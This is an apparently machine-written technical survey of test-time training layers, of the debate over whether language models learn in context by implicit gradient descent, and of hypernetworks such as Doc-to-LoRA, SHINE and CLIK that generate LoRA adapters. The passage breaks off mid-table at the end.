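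The inner-product loss has no minimum, and larger outputs can keep lowering it without coming closer to the values. LaCT limits this growth by normalizing its weights, but a lower loss still means only that the outputs align more closely with the values, not that they reproduce them accurately.

More steps can help when the inner loss measures something the task needs. *GradMem* (2026) describes a model that writes its context into a few memory vectors by gradient descent on a loss that measures how well it can reconstruct the context from them. On a test of retrieving stored pairs, GradMem with one write step did about as well as TTT-Linear. With more steps, it was the strongest method overall, although its memory held only 1,024 numbers, compared with about 17,000 for TTT-Linear and 49,000 for LaCT.

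### Updating the hidden layers

The success of Variant 1 raises the question of whether inner models gain anything from updating more than their last matrix. *Modular TTT* (2026) also found no benefit from deeper fast-weight memories and traces this to how gradient steps act on products of matrices. In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, the weights a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give f(x) = x. But one gradient step with a key of 1, a value of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction from 1 to 1.44 in the first case and to about 21 in the second. Outer training therefore has to find starting weights that compute the right function and also respond well to a gradient step.

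Computing exact updates for deep inner models is also slow, because tokens must be processed one at a time. Each token's gradient depends, through the nonlinear hidden layer, on the weights produced by the previous token's update. Existing layers avoid this sequential processing by computing every gradient in a block of tokens at the weights from the start of the block, so the gradients don't reflect updates from earlier tokens in the same block. TTT-MLP, the version of TTT-Linear with a hidden layer, uses blocks of 16 tokens, and LaCT uses blocks of thousands.

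*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) replaced the blocks with repeated guesses of the gradients. It first assumes that every token's gradient for the hidden layer is zero. Given a guess, the hidden weights at each token are decayed sums, so the method can compute them for the whole text in parallel. The last matrix then follows a gated delta rule on the resulting features, which also runs in parallel. A backward pass uses both results to produce a better guess. A correct guess comes back unchanged, so the exact token-by-token updates are a fixed point of the procedure. The main models use two rounds of guessing to read a prompt and take one exact gradient step per token when generating text.

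Loo and colleagues trained models with 340 million weights on the same data. The recall column gives accuracy at extracting facts from web pages.

| Layer | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 26.57 | 32.5% |
| TTT-MLP | 26.12 | 33.1% |
| ParaTTT | 25.46 | 41.9% |
| Softmax attention | 25.34 | 54.6% |

At 1.3 billion weights, ParaTTT again beat Gated DeltaNet, with a perplexity of 15.21 against 15.78 and recall of 62.8% against 59.0%. The models weren't matched for memory or training speed. ParaTTT keeps two matrices of fast weights per head instead of one, and the smaller ParaTTT model trained at about a third of Gated DeltaNet's speed. Each result also comes from a single training run.

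Loo and colleagues switched off the hidden-layer updates in trained models to measure how much they contribute. The perplexity of the smaller ParaTTT model rose from 25.46 to 61.3, but in a version whose last matrix starts at zero, it rose only from 26.06 to 26.28. The gradient reaches the hidden layer through the last matrix, so in that version the hidden layer receives no gradient at first. The standard version starts with a learned matrix and subtracts its initial output, which lets the hidden layer adapt from the first token without adding a constant bias.

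Like Hu's sign reversal, switching off updates after training shows what a trained model relies on, but not what it would need if trained without them. The main comparisons don't include the counterpart of Variant 1, which would be a ParaTTT language model trained from the start with a fixed hidden layer. Loo and colleagues say their experiments don't establish that block updates explain Liu and colleagues' findings.

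Small models gave clearer evidence that hidden updates can add an ability. On parity with sequences of 256 tokens, two-layer ParaTTT models averaged 97.6% with two rounds and 100% with five, compared with 63.3% for Gated DeltaNet. Without hidden updates, ParaTTT performed at chance. A linear memory can also solve parity if its write strength may exceed 1, so the task doesn't require a nonlinear inner model.

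ParaTTT also shows how closely a model adapts to the inner procedure it was trained with. More rounds bring the computation closer to exact gradient descent, but the 1.3-billion-weight model's recall fell from 62.8% with two rounds to 44.4% with ten. When Loo and colleagues randomly varied the number of rounds during training, recall fell only slightly, from 63.6% with two rounds to 61.9% with ten.

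## Comparisons of in-context learning and gradient descent in pretrained language models

GPT-style models learn from examples in a prompt, although their attention layers contain no inner loss and nobody trained them on regression problems. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that such a model implicitly fine-tunes itself. They argued that the forward pass turns the examples into something like gradients, which attention then applies. Later studies undermined most of the evidence for this but did not rule out every form of gradient descent.

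### Attention rewritten as fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues start from the known result that the updates gradient descent makes to a linear layer act like linear attention, with error signals as the values. They then run the argument in reverse. They drop the softmax from GPT's attention and separate the part of the output that comes from the examples:

W_ZSL q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W_ZSL + ΔW)q

W_ZSL is the fast weights the layer would have with no examples in the prompt, and ΔW is Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Because ΔW is added to W_ZSL as a gradient update would be, "Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" calls the attention values vᵢ "meta-gradients".

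One objection to the reversal is that it calls vᵢ an error signal without supplying a loss on the task. Error signals in gradient descent come from a loss, whereas vᵢ is whatever the value matrix produces from a token. If every sum of values times keys counts as a gradient update, then every linear attention layer performs gradient descent by definition, even one with random weights. The inner-product loss fits all such layers, so its existence is no evidence of what GPT learned.

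Dai and colleagues also list four properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share. The first, that both perform gradient descent, is the claim in dispute. The other three are that both use the same examples, process them in the same order, and act on attention keys and values. These three hold largely because Dai and colleagues designed the fine-tuning to make one pass through the prompt's examples, in the prompt's order, and to change only the key and value matrices. The evidence for the disputed claim therefore has to come from their experiments.

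"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks, using up to 32 examples. The smaller model's accuracy averaged about 55% with no examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in the prompt. In-context learning, supposedly a form of implicit fine-tuning, thus worked much better than actual fine-tuning.

In-context learning corrected 86% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. On SST2, a set of movie reviews, the figure for the smaller model was 92%, but in-context learning classified 93% of all the reviews correctly, so a high percentage was likely even if the two methods had little in common.

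Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the outputs of the attention layers. The cosine similarity between the changes averaged 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. They then built an attention layer by analogy with momentum, adding a moving average of past values to the output. It raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They took the improvement as further support, but noted that the change favors recent tokens, which was already known to help language models. This preference could explain the improvement without gradient descent.

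### Similarity in untrained models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a flaw in the score for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length one before subtracting the vector for the prompt without examples.

Suppose two random changes, r and r′, are added separately to that vector, z. Each change is about 1.7 times as long as z and unrelated to z or to the other change, so both sums are twice as long as z. After scaling and subtraction, the results are proportional to r − z and r′ − z. The shared −z gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported, even though r and r′ are unrelated. When Deutch and colleagues subtracted without scaling first, the GPT model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

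They also corrected a second score, which had compared attention weights instead of the changes in them. They then computed both corrected scores for models that can't learn from a prompt because most or all of their weights are still random. The table shows their results averaged over five tasks.

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
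|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

In Deutch and colleagues' comparison, the untrained models score at least as well as the trained one on attention outputs, but the trained model has the highest average on attention weights. So their claim that the untrained models do at least as well on both is too strong. Still, a similarity that also appears in untrained models can't be evidence of a learning algorithm that the model acquired in training.

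Their other objection is that in a forward pass, the examples can affect a layer only through the layers before it, while in fine-tuning, the layer's gradient also depends on all the layers after it. Deutch and colleagues call this discrepancy layer causality, and they designed a version of gradient descent that avoids it. In their version, each layer predicts the next token itself and updates its weights using only that prediction's error.

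Across six tasks, this version raised the similarity to in-context learning from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. The scores remained low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the method did better only because its gradients were larger.

They also point out that researchers use "gradient descent" to mean two different things. In the regression experiments, it updates a small linear model that the transformer represents while reading the prompt. In Dai and colleagues' account, it updates the transformer's own weights, through a gradient that would be very complicated to compute. Evidence against Dai and colleagues' account therefore doesn't count against the claim about the regression experiments.

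### Weights of pretrained models

The regression results don't necessarily apply to language models. In a comment on the forum post *Paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, von Oswald limited his claim to the simple problems his group had studied and said he was looking for a way to test pretrained models. Shen and colleagues distinguish the claim that some weights implement gradient descent from the claim that pretraining produces those weights. They stress that the regression transformers were trained on the same kind of problem they later had to solve, while a language model learns to predict ordinary text.

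Shen and colleagues looked for signs of the constructed matrices in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Its token vectors have 4,096 entries. If x and y each had 4,096 entries, the key and query matrices in the construction would each have 8,192 rows and columns. Each would contain 4,096 ones, and more than 99.99% of its entries would be zeros. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros. LLaMA's matrices contain far fewer values near zero.

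This is weak evidence, because the zeros depend on how a model arranges its token vectors. For example, the matrix (1, 0; 0, 0) keeps the first entry of a vector and deletes the second. If a model stores the same information in directions rotated by 45 degrees, the matrix for the same operation is (0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5), which has no zeros. Nothing in training favors the first arrangement. Counting zeros can therefore rule out the construction as written, but not a rotated copy of it.

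Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, another open language model, through part of its training. Its ability to classify news stories from examples stayed about the same while its weights kept changing. They infer that in-context learning doesn't depend on one special set of weights, so a proof for a single set isn't enough. Their objection to the proof is fair, but many different sets of weights can implement the same algorithm.

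### Sensitivity to the order of examples

Language models can give different answers when the same examples appear in a different order. Shen and colleagues used this to test whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent, since two equivalent algorithms must respond to reordering in the same way. They gave LLaMA-7B eight labeled news stories in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied.

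LLaMA's output probabilities varied with the order of the examples in the prompt. Full-batch gradient descent can't produce this variation, because it adds up the gradients from all the examples before each step. In-context learning in LLaMA therefore isn't equivalent to full-batch gradient descent, whether on the whole model or on some smaller model inside it.

This argument does not apply to methods that take a step after every example, such as delta-rule layers, which update after every token, because their result depends on the order of the examples. Suppose a model with one weight starts at zero and sees two examples, both with the input 1, whose targets are 2 and 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight ends at 2.5 if the example with target 2 comes first, and at 2 if the example with target 4 comes first. Deutch and colleagues make the same objection and note that Dai and colleagues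 had fine-tuned on one example at a time.

Theory also points toward sequential methods. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an analysis of transformers whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, as in GPT. In these models, the gradient-descent construction becomes online gradient descent, which updates as examples arrive. Its steps don't shrink, so it may never converge to the best solution.

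Shen and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated the test with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from only some of the examples, and with Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes. In-context learning was still much more sensitive to the order of the examples than either method, so they concluded that in-context learning is unlikely to be equivalent to these methods.

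The scope of this argument depends on the learning rate. In the one-weight example, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 shrinks the gap between the two orders from 0.5 to 0.02, with results of 0.58 and 0.56. A sequential learner with large steps could be much more sensitive to order than the optimizers in the test. The result counts against SGD and Adam at the settings Shen and colleagues used, but it doesn't rule out sequential gradient descent in general.

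### Differences in output

Shen and colleagues then compared LLaMA-7B's predictions when prompted with one to eight examples and when fine-tuned on the same examples. They fine-tuned for 200 passes at several learning rates. In some runs they updated the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, where earlier work suggested an inner model might be.

The comparison used each version's ten most probable tokens. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model shared fewer of these tokens than two models prompted with the same examples in different orders. Accuracy also differed. Fine-tuning on eight news stories gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 stories to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues describe that level as comparable to prompting with far fewer stories.

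One of their own controls weakens the conclusion about tokens. When they compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also shared few of their top tokens. Since gradient descent at one setting often doesn't match gradient descent at another, a mismatch with prompting doesn't show that prompting uses a different kind of algorithm. Fine-tuning for 200 passes over eight examples is also very different from the few steps that a forward pass could take.

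Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test every part of the model that might serve as the inner model, and that equivalence for every task and every pretrained model may be too strong a hypothesis. They describe the equivalence as an open question.

Other findings suggest that examples often help a model recognize a task it already knows. Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that performance didn't fall dramatically. An algorithm that fitted a new model to those labels would have learned noise. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do start to learn from switched labels, so how much a model recognizes and how much it learns seems to depend on its size. Shen and colleagues add that the prompt "Think step by step" improves answers without any examples, so gradient descent on examples can't explain that improvement.

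### Context as a change in weights

Dherin and colleagues proved an exact identity for softmax attention. It applies to a block made of an attention layer and a feedforward network whose first matrix is W. Let A(x) be the attention output for a query token x alone, and A(C, x) the output when the context C comes before it. The context changes the attention output by ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x).

The feedforward network receives the attention output only after W has multiplied it. Removing the context therefore makes no difference if a new matrix, W + ΔW, turns A(x) into what W made of A(C, x). This requires ΔW A(x) = WΔA, and the smallest matrix that satisfies it is

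ΔW = (WΔA)A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The check takes one line, because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖²:

(W + ΔW)A(x) = WA(x) + WΔA = WA(C, x)

The only condition is that A(x) isn't zero. Most transformers also add the attention output directly to the block's result, and in those blocks a bias must change by ΔA as well.

For example, let W be the single row (1, 2), and suppose the context moves the attention output from (1, 0) to (3, 1). With the context, W multiplied by (3, 1) gives 5. The formula gives ΔW = (4, 0), and the new matrix (5, 2) multiplied by (1, 0) also gives 5.

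For a second query, the context moves the attention output from (0, 1) to (2, 2). The correct result is 6, but the matrix (5, 2) gives 2, the same as without context. This query needs its own update, (0, 4). Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights that is used for all queries.

The derivation holds for any weights, including random ones, and for any prompt, even one with no examples. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. An untrained network that learns nothing from its prompt satisfies the identity exactly, so the identity alone is not evidence of learning by optimization. Dherin and colleagues say that the weight update belongs to a different computation, "never performed on the hardware".

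They also add the context one token at a time and write the resulting series of updates as gradient descent. Any additive update can be written this way, so they argue that the description is useful because the gradient measures how much each new token changes the attention output for the query. The gradient is zero when a token does not change that output.

In transformers trained on linear regression, these implicit updates lowered the test loss much as fine-tuning with SGD on the same examples did, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. The implicit updates shrank toward zero as the prompt grew when the model used attention, but stayed erratic when it used a recurrent layer of similar size, which may help explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

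The similarity to SGD is the result relevant to optimization, and it comes from models trained on the task in question. Untrained models would be a useful control, as they were for Deutch and colleagues.

Dherin and colleagues also see practical uses for these weight updates. Each ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, the same form as the edits researchers use to change single facts in a language model. No single update reproduces a context exactly for every query, but they fitted one to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer regression model, and it approximated the effect of the context on new queries too. This could eventually allow a small change in weights to replace a long prompt.

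### The identity in larger models

The original identity covered the last token in a simplified block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended it to every token position, to every block in a stack, and to the layer normalization arrangement standard in large language models. Each position needs a different update. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formulas on five-layer transformers trained for regression and left tests on language models to later work.

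Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, had already tested a related method on real language models. They asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to give a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the prompt and instead computed new weights for each token of the answer. With 32-bit numbers, the one-billion-weight model produced the same tokens as it had with the prompt. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it matched 87.5% of them, and a more stable formula raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon, another language model, and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its prompt.

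These tests confirm the algebra at large scale, but they couldn't have revealed a learning algorithm. The procedure runs the model with the full prompt and records each layer's output. It then solves for weights that give the same results without the prompt, and infinitely many other weight changes would work equally well. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs a learning algorithm in normal use.

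### Tests from 2026

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) compares the effect of prompts containing a model's earlier outputs and their scores to policy gradient methods, which train a model by making high-scoring outputs more likely. It proves that attention with suitable weights can combine examples in proportion to their scores, much as the policy gradient algorithm REINFORCE does. In experiments, several language models shifted their outputs toward the high-scoring examples, and their attention weights correlated strongly with the scores. However, the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, and a model that imitated the best examples would also produce both results.

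No published test appears to have settled whether current large language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. This is partly because the hypothesis doesn't specify the inner model, the loss or the step size, so a negative result rules out only the combination that researchers tried. In the regression experiments, researchers could specify all three in advance and check the transformer's predictions against them. Nobody has yet done this for a prompt that asks a language model to sort news stories by topic.

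## Hypernetworks that write adapter weights in one pass, compared with training

If a language model learns from its prompt by gradient descent, nobody knows what inner model it trains or what loss it minimizes. More is known about hypernetworks that generate LoRA adapters, because their designers choose the training run that a forward pass should replace. Researchers can also run that training and compare the results. Generated adapters have often beaten adapters from short training runs at answering questions about a document, but have also failed in ways that training did not.

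### Context distillation and its replacement

A language model that has to answer many questions about one manual can read the manual every time, which is slow and uses a lot of memory, or it can be trained to store the contents in its weights. Context distillation trains the model to do this. The model with the manual in its prompt, called the teacher, answers some questions, and the same model without the manual, called the student, trains to give the same answers.

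The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two agree, and 0.37 if the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives each 0.5. Gradient descent lowers this loss by adjusting a LoRA adapter, and training must start over for each new document.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork to replace that training run with one forward pass. Researchers call this amortized optimization because the compute-intensive optimization happens once, when the network is trained, and the network then outputs solutions directly.

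### How Doc-to-LoRA turns a document into an adapter

The main experiments adapt Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights. The frozen model first reads the document, and the program records the vectors that enter each layer. A document of N tokens gives N vectors per layer, but the adapter must have a fixed size.

Cross-attention solves this problem. In the attention layers described so far, the same tokens supply the queries, keys and values. In Doc-to-LoRA's cross-attention, the queries start as eight learned vectors that are the same for every document, while the document's vectors supply the keys and values. Each query returns one weighted average, so the output is always eight vectors, however long the document is. The hypernetwork repeats this over eight blocks.

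Output heads, which are learned matrices for each layer, then turn each of the eight vectors into one row of a matrix A and one column of a matrix B. These are the two thin matrices of a rank-8 LoRA adapter. The program adds their product to one frozen matrix in the layer's feedforward network, with a learned scale α:

new W = W + αBA

For a long document, the program cuts the text into chunks of up to about 8,000 tokens and generates a separate A and B for each. It then stacks the A matrices on top of one another and sets the B matrices side by side, so three chunks give an adapter of rank 24. Multiplying out the joined matrices for two chunks gives

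(B₁ B₂)(A₁; A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Joining the adapters along the rank dimension is therefore the same as adding their updates. The hypernetwork processes each chunk separately, so it adds new content regardless of what the adapter already holds, as linear attention does.

### Training and use

During training, the language model stays frozen, and gradient descent updates only the hypernetwork's weights to lower the average distillation loss over many documents and questions. Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages, and had a larger Gemma model write ten questions for each.

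The trained system computes no loss and no gradient when someone uses it on a new document. In the published pseudocode, it runs the frozen model on the document, passes the recorded vectors through the hypernetwork, joins the chunks, adds the adapter and answers the user's question. The hypernetwork receives no questions or teacher's answers, so it has nothing to check its adapter against. It performs the same number of operations whether the adapter contains a correct date or a wrong one.

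Training the hypernetwork took about five days on eight graphics processors, or 960 processor-hours. One of the distillation baselines takes 465 seconds per document, so it could distill about 7,400 documents in the same processor time. The hypernetwork is worth training only if people will use it on more documents than that, or if they can't wait several minutes for each one.

### Scores against distillation

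Charakorn and colleagues compared the hypernetwork with two kinds of distillation, one that trains on model-generated questions about the document and one that trains on the test question itself. The second serves as an upper bound but has no practical use, because the teacher must already have answered the question with access to the document.

The table shows results on three benchmarks of questions about long documents. Scores measure word overlap between the model's answers and reference answers, scaled so that 1 is the model's score with the document in its prompt. Times are for the first benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

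| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | QASPER | MultiFieldQA | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question | 0.901 | 0.945 | 1.041 | 40 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.857 | 0.534 | 0.481 | 0.2 s |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 0.480 | 0.528 | 465 s |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 0.704 | 0.446 | 0.419 | 73 s |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, one 0.2-second pass of Doc-to-LoRA scored higher than nearly eight minutes of training and came close to the upper bound. On each of the other two benchmarks, it recovered only about half of the full-context score, and on MultiFieldQA it scored lower than distillation on 25 questions. Even with the document in its prompt, the model scored only 0.339 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so a relative score of 0.857 there is an absolute score of about 0.29.

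Another test used 100 examples from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short Wikipedia passages. Doc-to-LoRA scored 0.866. Distillation scored 0.506 with 20 generated questions, 0.601 with 50 and 0.650 with 100, and the 100-question version took more than ten minutes per passage. Because the distillation score was still rising, Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation to overtake the hypernetwork with hundreds or thousands of questions. On a larger SQuAD sample the gap was narrower, with 0.814 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.689 for distillation with 20 questions.

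A version of the hypernetwork trained only on web pages scored 0.838 on SQuAD, slightly higher than the version whose training data included SQuAD passages. Those passages therefore don't seem to explain the hypernetwork's lead on SQuAD.

### Similar effects from different weights

These scores show that one pass can affect a model's answers much as a training run does, but not that it produces similar weights. Charakorn and colleagues describe the hypernetwork as a mapping from a document to the weight updates that distillation would produce, but its training data contain no such updates. The loss compares only next-token probabilities, and many different adapters can produce the same probabilities.

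One reason is that different choices of B and A can produce the same LoRA update. Multiplying B by an invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. For example, B = 2 and A = 3 give the same product as B = 6 and A = 1. Different products can also have the same effect on the inputs they receive. For the input (1, 0), the updates (4, 0) and (4, 7) both add 4 to the output. Their effects differ only when the input's second entry is nonzero, as in (0, 1).

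Two models can also get the same score without computing the same function. If each answers eight of ten questions correctly, there may be only six that both get right.

Charakorn and colleagues found inputs on which the two methods clearly differ. They kept the SQuAD questions but replaced each passage with unrelated text, so that a good adapter would leave the model's general knowledge unchanged.

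| Method | Text replaced by "You are a useful assistant." | Text replaced by a book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the text in its prompt | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| Distillation on 10 generated questions | 0.211 | 0.203 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.096 | 0.126 |

Distillation didn't lower the score, while Doc-to-LoRA cut it by half in one case and by more than a quarter in the other. For the one-line assistant prompt, a likely reason is that teacher and student give nearly the same answers from the start. The loss is then close to zero and gradient descent hardly changes the weights, just as the delta rule changes nothing when its error is zero. The hypernetwork computes no error, so it writes an adapter even when there is little to correct. This doesn't explain the result for the book chapter, where teacher and student did differ at the start.

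### Where the hypernetwork departs from an optimizer

In another test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in filler text. They trained a simplified hypernetwork for this test on texts of at most 256 tokens, divided into one to eight chunks. It still found the number almost every time in texts of up to 40 chunks, or about 40,000 tokens, although the Gemma model itself can process only about 8,000. Accuracy fell gradually on longer texts.

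The adapter's rank grows with the number of chunks, so lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause. Because the updates add together, each chunk of filler can interfere with the one update that stores the number, and no later step corrects the sum. Distillation on the same text could continue until the loss showed that the model could return the number.

Charakorn and colleagues also swapped the roles of question and document: they gave the question to the hypernetwork and only the document to the model. In the table, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, and precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer.

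| Setting | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Question and document in the prompt | 0.886 | 0.876 |
| Document in the adapter | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| Question in the adapter | 0.587 | 0.044 |
| Question in the prompt, no document | 0.185 | 0.205 |

The paper treats the recall of 0.587 as encouraging because the hypernetwork had never trained on such a task. But a model that repeated much of the document would also have high recall and very low precision. The last row can't rule this out, since that model had no document to repeat. Some published responses do address the missing question. With "What team did the Panthers defeat?" in its adapter, the model answered that the Panthers had defeated the Cardinals. So the adapter carries some information about the question, but the model no longer follows the instruction to give only the answer.

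Charakorn and colleagues suggest two reasons why the hypernetwork beats distillation that uses only a few questions. It may imitate distillation on many more questions than anyone generates for one document, since it has trained on questions about millions of texts. It may also have learned a biased form of distillation, suited only to questions about the document. The test with unrelated text supports the second suggestion, but both could be true. They propose correcting the bias by adding irrelevant questions to the training data. The developers would have to retrain Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork to do this, whereas a user of ordinary distillation could add such questions to the loss for a single document.

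### SHINE and CLIK

Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's update from the vectors entering that layer, so an early layer's update, unlike a fine-tuning gradient, can't depend on later layers. Two other designs let information pass between layers in both directions. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this flow to backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer from the output. The comparison is about which layers can influence which, and SHINE computes no gradient when it generates an adapter.

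SHINE appends 148 learned memory tokens to the document. The language model, fitted with a trained adapter for reading, processes the document and tokens together. A small transformer then mixes information across the memory vectors from all layers. These vectors contain as many numbers as the new adapter, so SHINE simply reshapes them into A and B.

SHINE's training also differs from Doc-to-LoRA's. SHINE was first trained to generate adapters that let the model reproduce a text, including texts with the last 10% to 30% missing. It was then trained on written answers to questions. It was never trained to match a teacher's probabilities, so its adapters approximate the result of fine-tuning on text and answers, not of context distillation.

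SHINE generated an adapter in 0.3 seconds and reached an F1 score of 55.6 on questions about passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search data. F1 combines precision and recall. Fine-tuning an adapter of the same rank for each passage took 29.3 seconds and reached 33.0. The model scored 69.4 with the passage in its prompt and 23.2 without it. The fine-tuning runs used only five conversations per passage, whereas most of SHINE's training questions at that stage came from the same collection as the test.

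*LatentSkill* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage with a SHINE-style generator that takes instructions for an agent as input. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, adapters generated from the instructions succeeded in 74.3% of tasks in familiar settings and 69.4% in new ones, compared with 45.7% and 50.0% for adapters trained separately for each skill. The generator had first trained on about 171,000 skill documents, while the separate adapters had 237 recorded ALFWorld runs, or about 47 per skill. A generator can beat training on one task because it uses what it learned from other tasks, and when it does, it isn't reproducing the result of that training.

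*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of designs. Its generator, CLIK, uses the frozen model to read the document and takes a learned weighted average of the vectors from all layers. It divides the adapter it will generate into small blocks and represents each block by a token. These tokens attend to the document and to one another, within and across layers, and CLIK then reassembles them into the adapter's matrices, A and B. Like Doc-to-LoRA, CLIK trains by context distillation.

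Zhong and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE using the same 4-billion-parameter language model, training texts and adapter shape as CLIK. They also wrote pairs of documents that differ in one invented fact, such as a made-up name, and asked the model the same question about each. The model can answer correctly for both documents only if their adapters carry different facts.

| Method | Average F1 on six benchmarks | Both documents of a pair correct | Training time (processor-hours) |
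|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 16.8 | 0.0% | – |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 13.6 | 22.8% | 13,000 |
| SHINE, retrained | 21.2 | 34.9% | 13,600 |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 56.3% | 39,100 |
| Document in the prompt | 50.4 | 88.6% | – |

The retrained Doc-to-LoRA scored worse than having no document at all, largely because its answers were longer. On SQuAD its recall was 79.1%, close to CLIK's 81.7%, but its precision was only 20.2%, against CLIK's 39.4%. The original Doc-to-LoRA was trained with instructions to answer briefly, and the retrained one was not. The paired documents are better evidence of CLIK's advantage because they test for a specific fact.

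CLIK also took three times as much computation to train. But enlarging Doc-to-LoRA's generator to CLIK's size hardly changed Doc-to-LoRA's average, and an enlarged SHINE reached only 25.3. When Zhong and colleagues stopped CLIK's tokens from attending to one another, CLIK's average fell to 11.4.

Much of a CLIK adapter is nearly the same for every document. Zhong and colleagues built a version that generates only one of the six matrices in each layer's adapter and shares the other five among all documents. It generates 1.47 million numbers per document instead of 21.2 million, and its average F1 was 26.4. The shared matrices come from ordinary training on the whole collection, so only a small part of each adapter is specific to its document.

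### A hypernetwork that equals a gradient step

For these large systems, the match with training is a matter of scores. A much simpler hypernetwork matches it exactly. It reads N pairs of inputs and targets and outputs a weight matrix for a linear model:

H = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

By the regression identity, one gradient step from zero on half the average squared error, with a learning rate of 1, produces these same weights. For the earlier pairs, (1, 0) with target 2 and (1, 1) with target 3, H is (2.5, 1.5). The hypernetwork has no loss in its code and no trained weights of its own.

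Linear attention can make the same predictions without forming H, whereas the hypernetwork calculates H once and can reuse it for every query. This is also the practical difference between leaving a document in the prompt and generating an adapter from it.

Matching more steps doesn't require a loop. If C is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, two gradient steps from zero lead to

2H − HC

which is (1.75, 1.0) in the example, as before. The exact least-squares solution, HC⁻¹, is (2, 1). A hypernetwork could calculate any of these in one pass, so the fact that it runs only once doesn't limit it to the equivalent of one gradient step.

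Nobody has shown a comparable identity for Doc-to-LoRA, and its limited inputs are an obstacle to finding one. The small hypernetwork receives the targets, which determine the gradient. The gradient of a distillation loss depends on the questions and the teacher's answers, and Doc-to-LoRA receives neither. To match a gradient step, it would have to infer the average gradient over questions like those in its training from the document alone. Its scores are compatible with this, but also with many other ways of producing a useful adapter.

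### One scale for hypernetworks, learned optimizers and prompts

*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes all these methods with one formula, f(x, g(D)). The function g turns a task's data D into a form that f can use, such as weights, and f combines the result with a query x to make a prediction. The methods differ in which of the two functions they train. The framework also covers learned optimizers, networks trained to turn gradients into weight updates.

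| Method | What g does with the data | What g passes on | What f is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Runs gradient descent | Weights | A fixed model |
| Learned optimizer | Computes gradients and applies learned updates, over many steps | Weights | A fixed model |
| Hypernetwork | Reads the data with a trained network, usually once | Weights | A fixed model |
| In-context learning | Leaves the examples as they are | The examples | A trained transformer |

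The division between f and g isn't unique. Mittal and colleagues point out that f can do any computation g does, but g can't do everything f does because it doesn't receive the query. They therefore assign everything that doesn't depend on the query to g. For linear attention, this puts the sum of target-times-input products in g, and the layer becomes the small hypernetwork above. The same layer can be described as learning in context or as generating weights, depending on how its computation is divided between f and g.

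Mittal and colleagues also trained transformers that are intermediate between hypernetworks and learned optimizers. At each step, the transformer receives the current weights of a linear model and a new batch of data, and returns better weights. Some versions received the examples themselves, some only the gradient, and some both. The table gives their errors on regression problems with 100 weights.

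| Steps | Gradient only | Examples only | Both |
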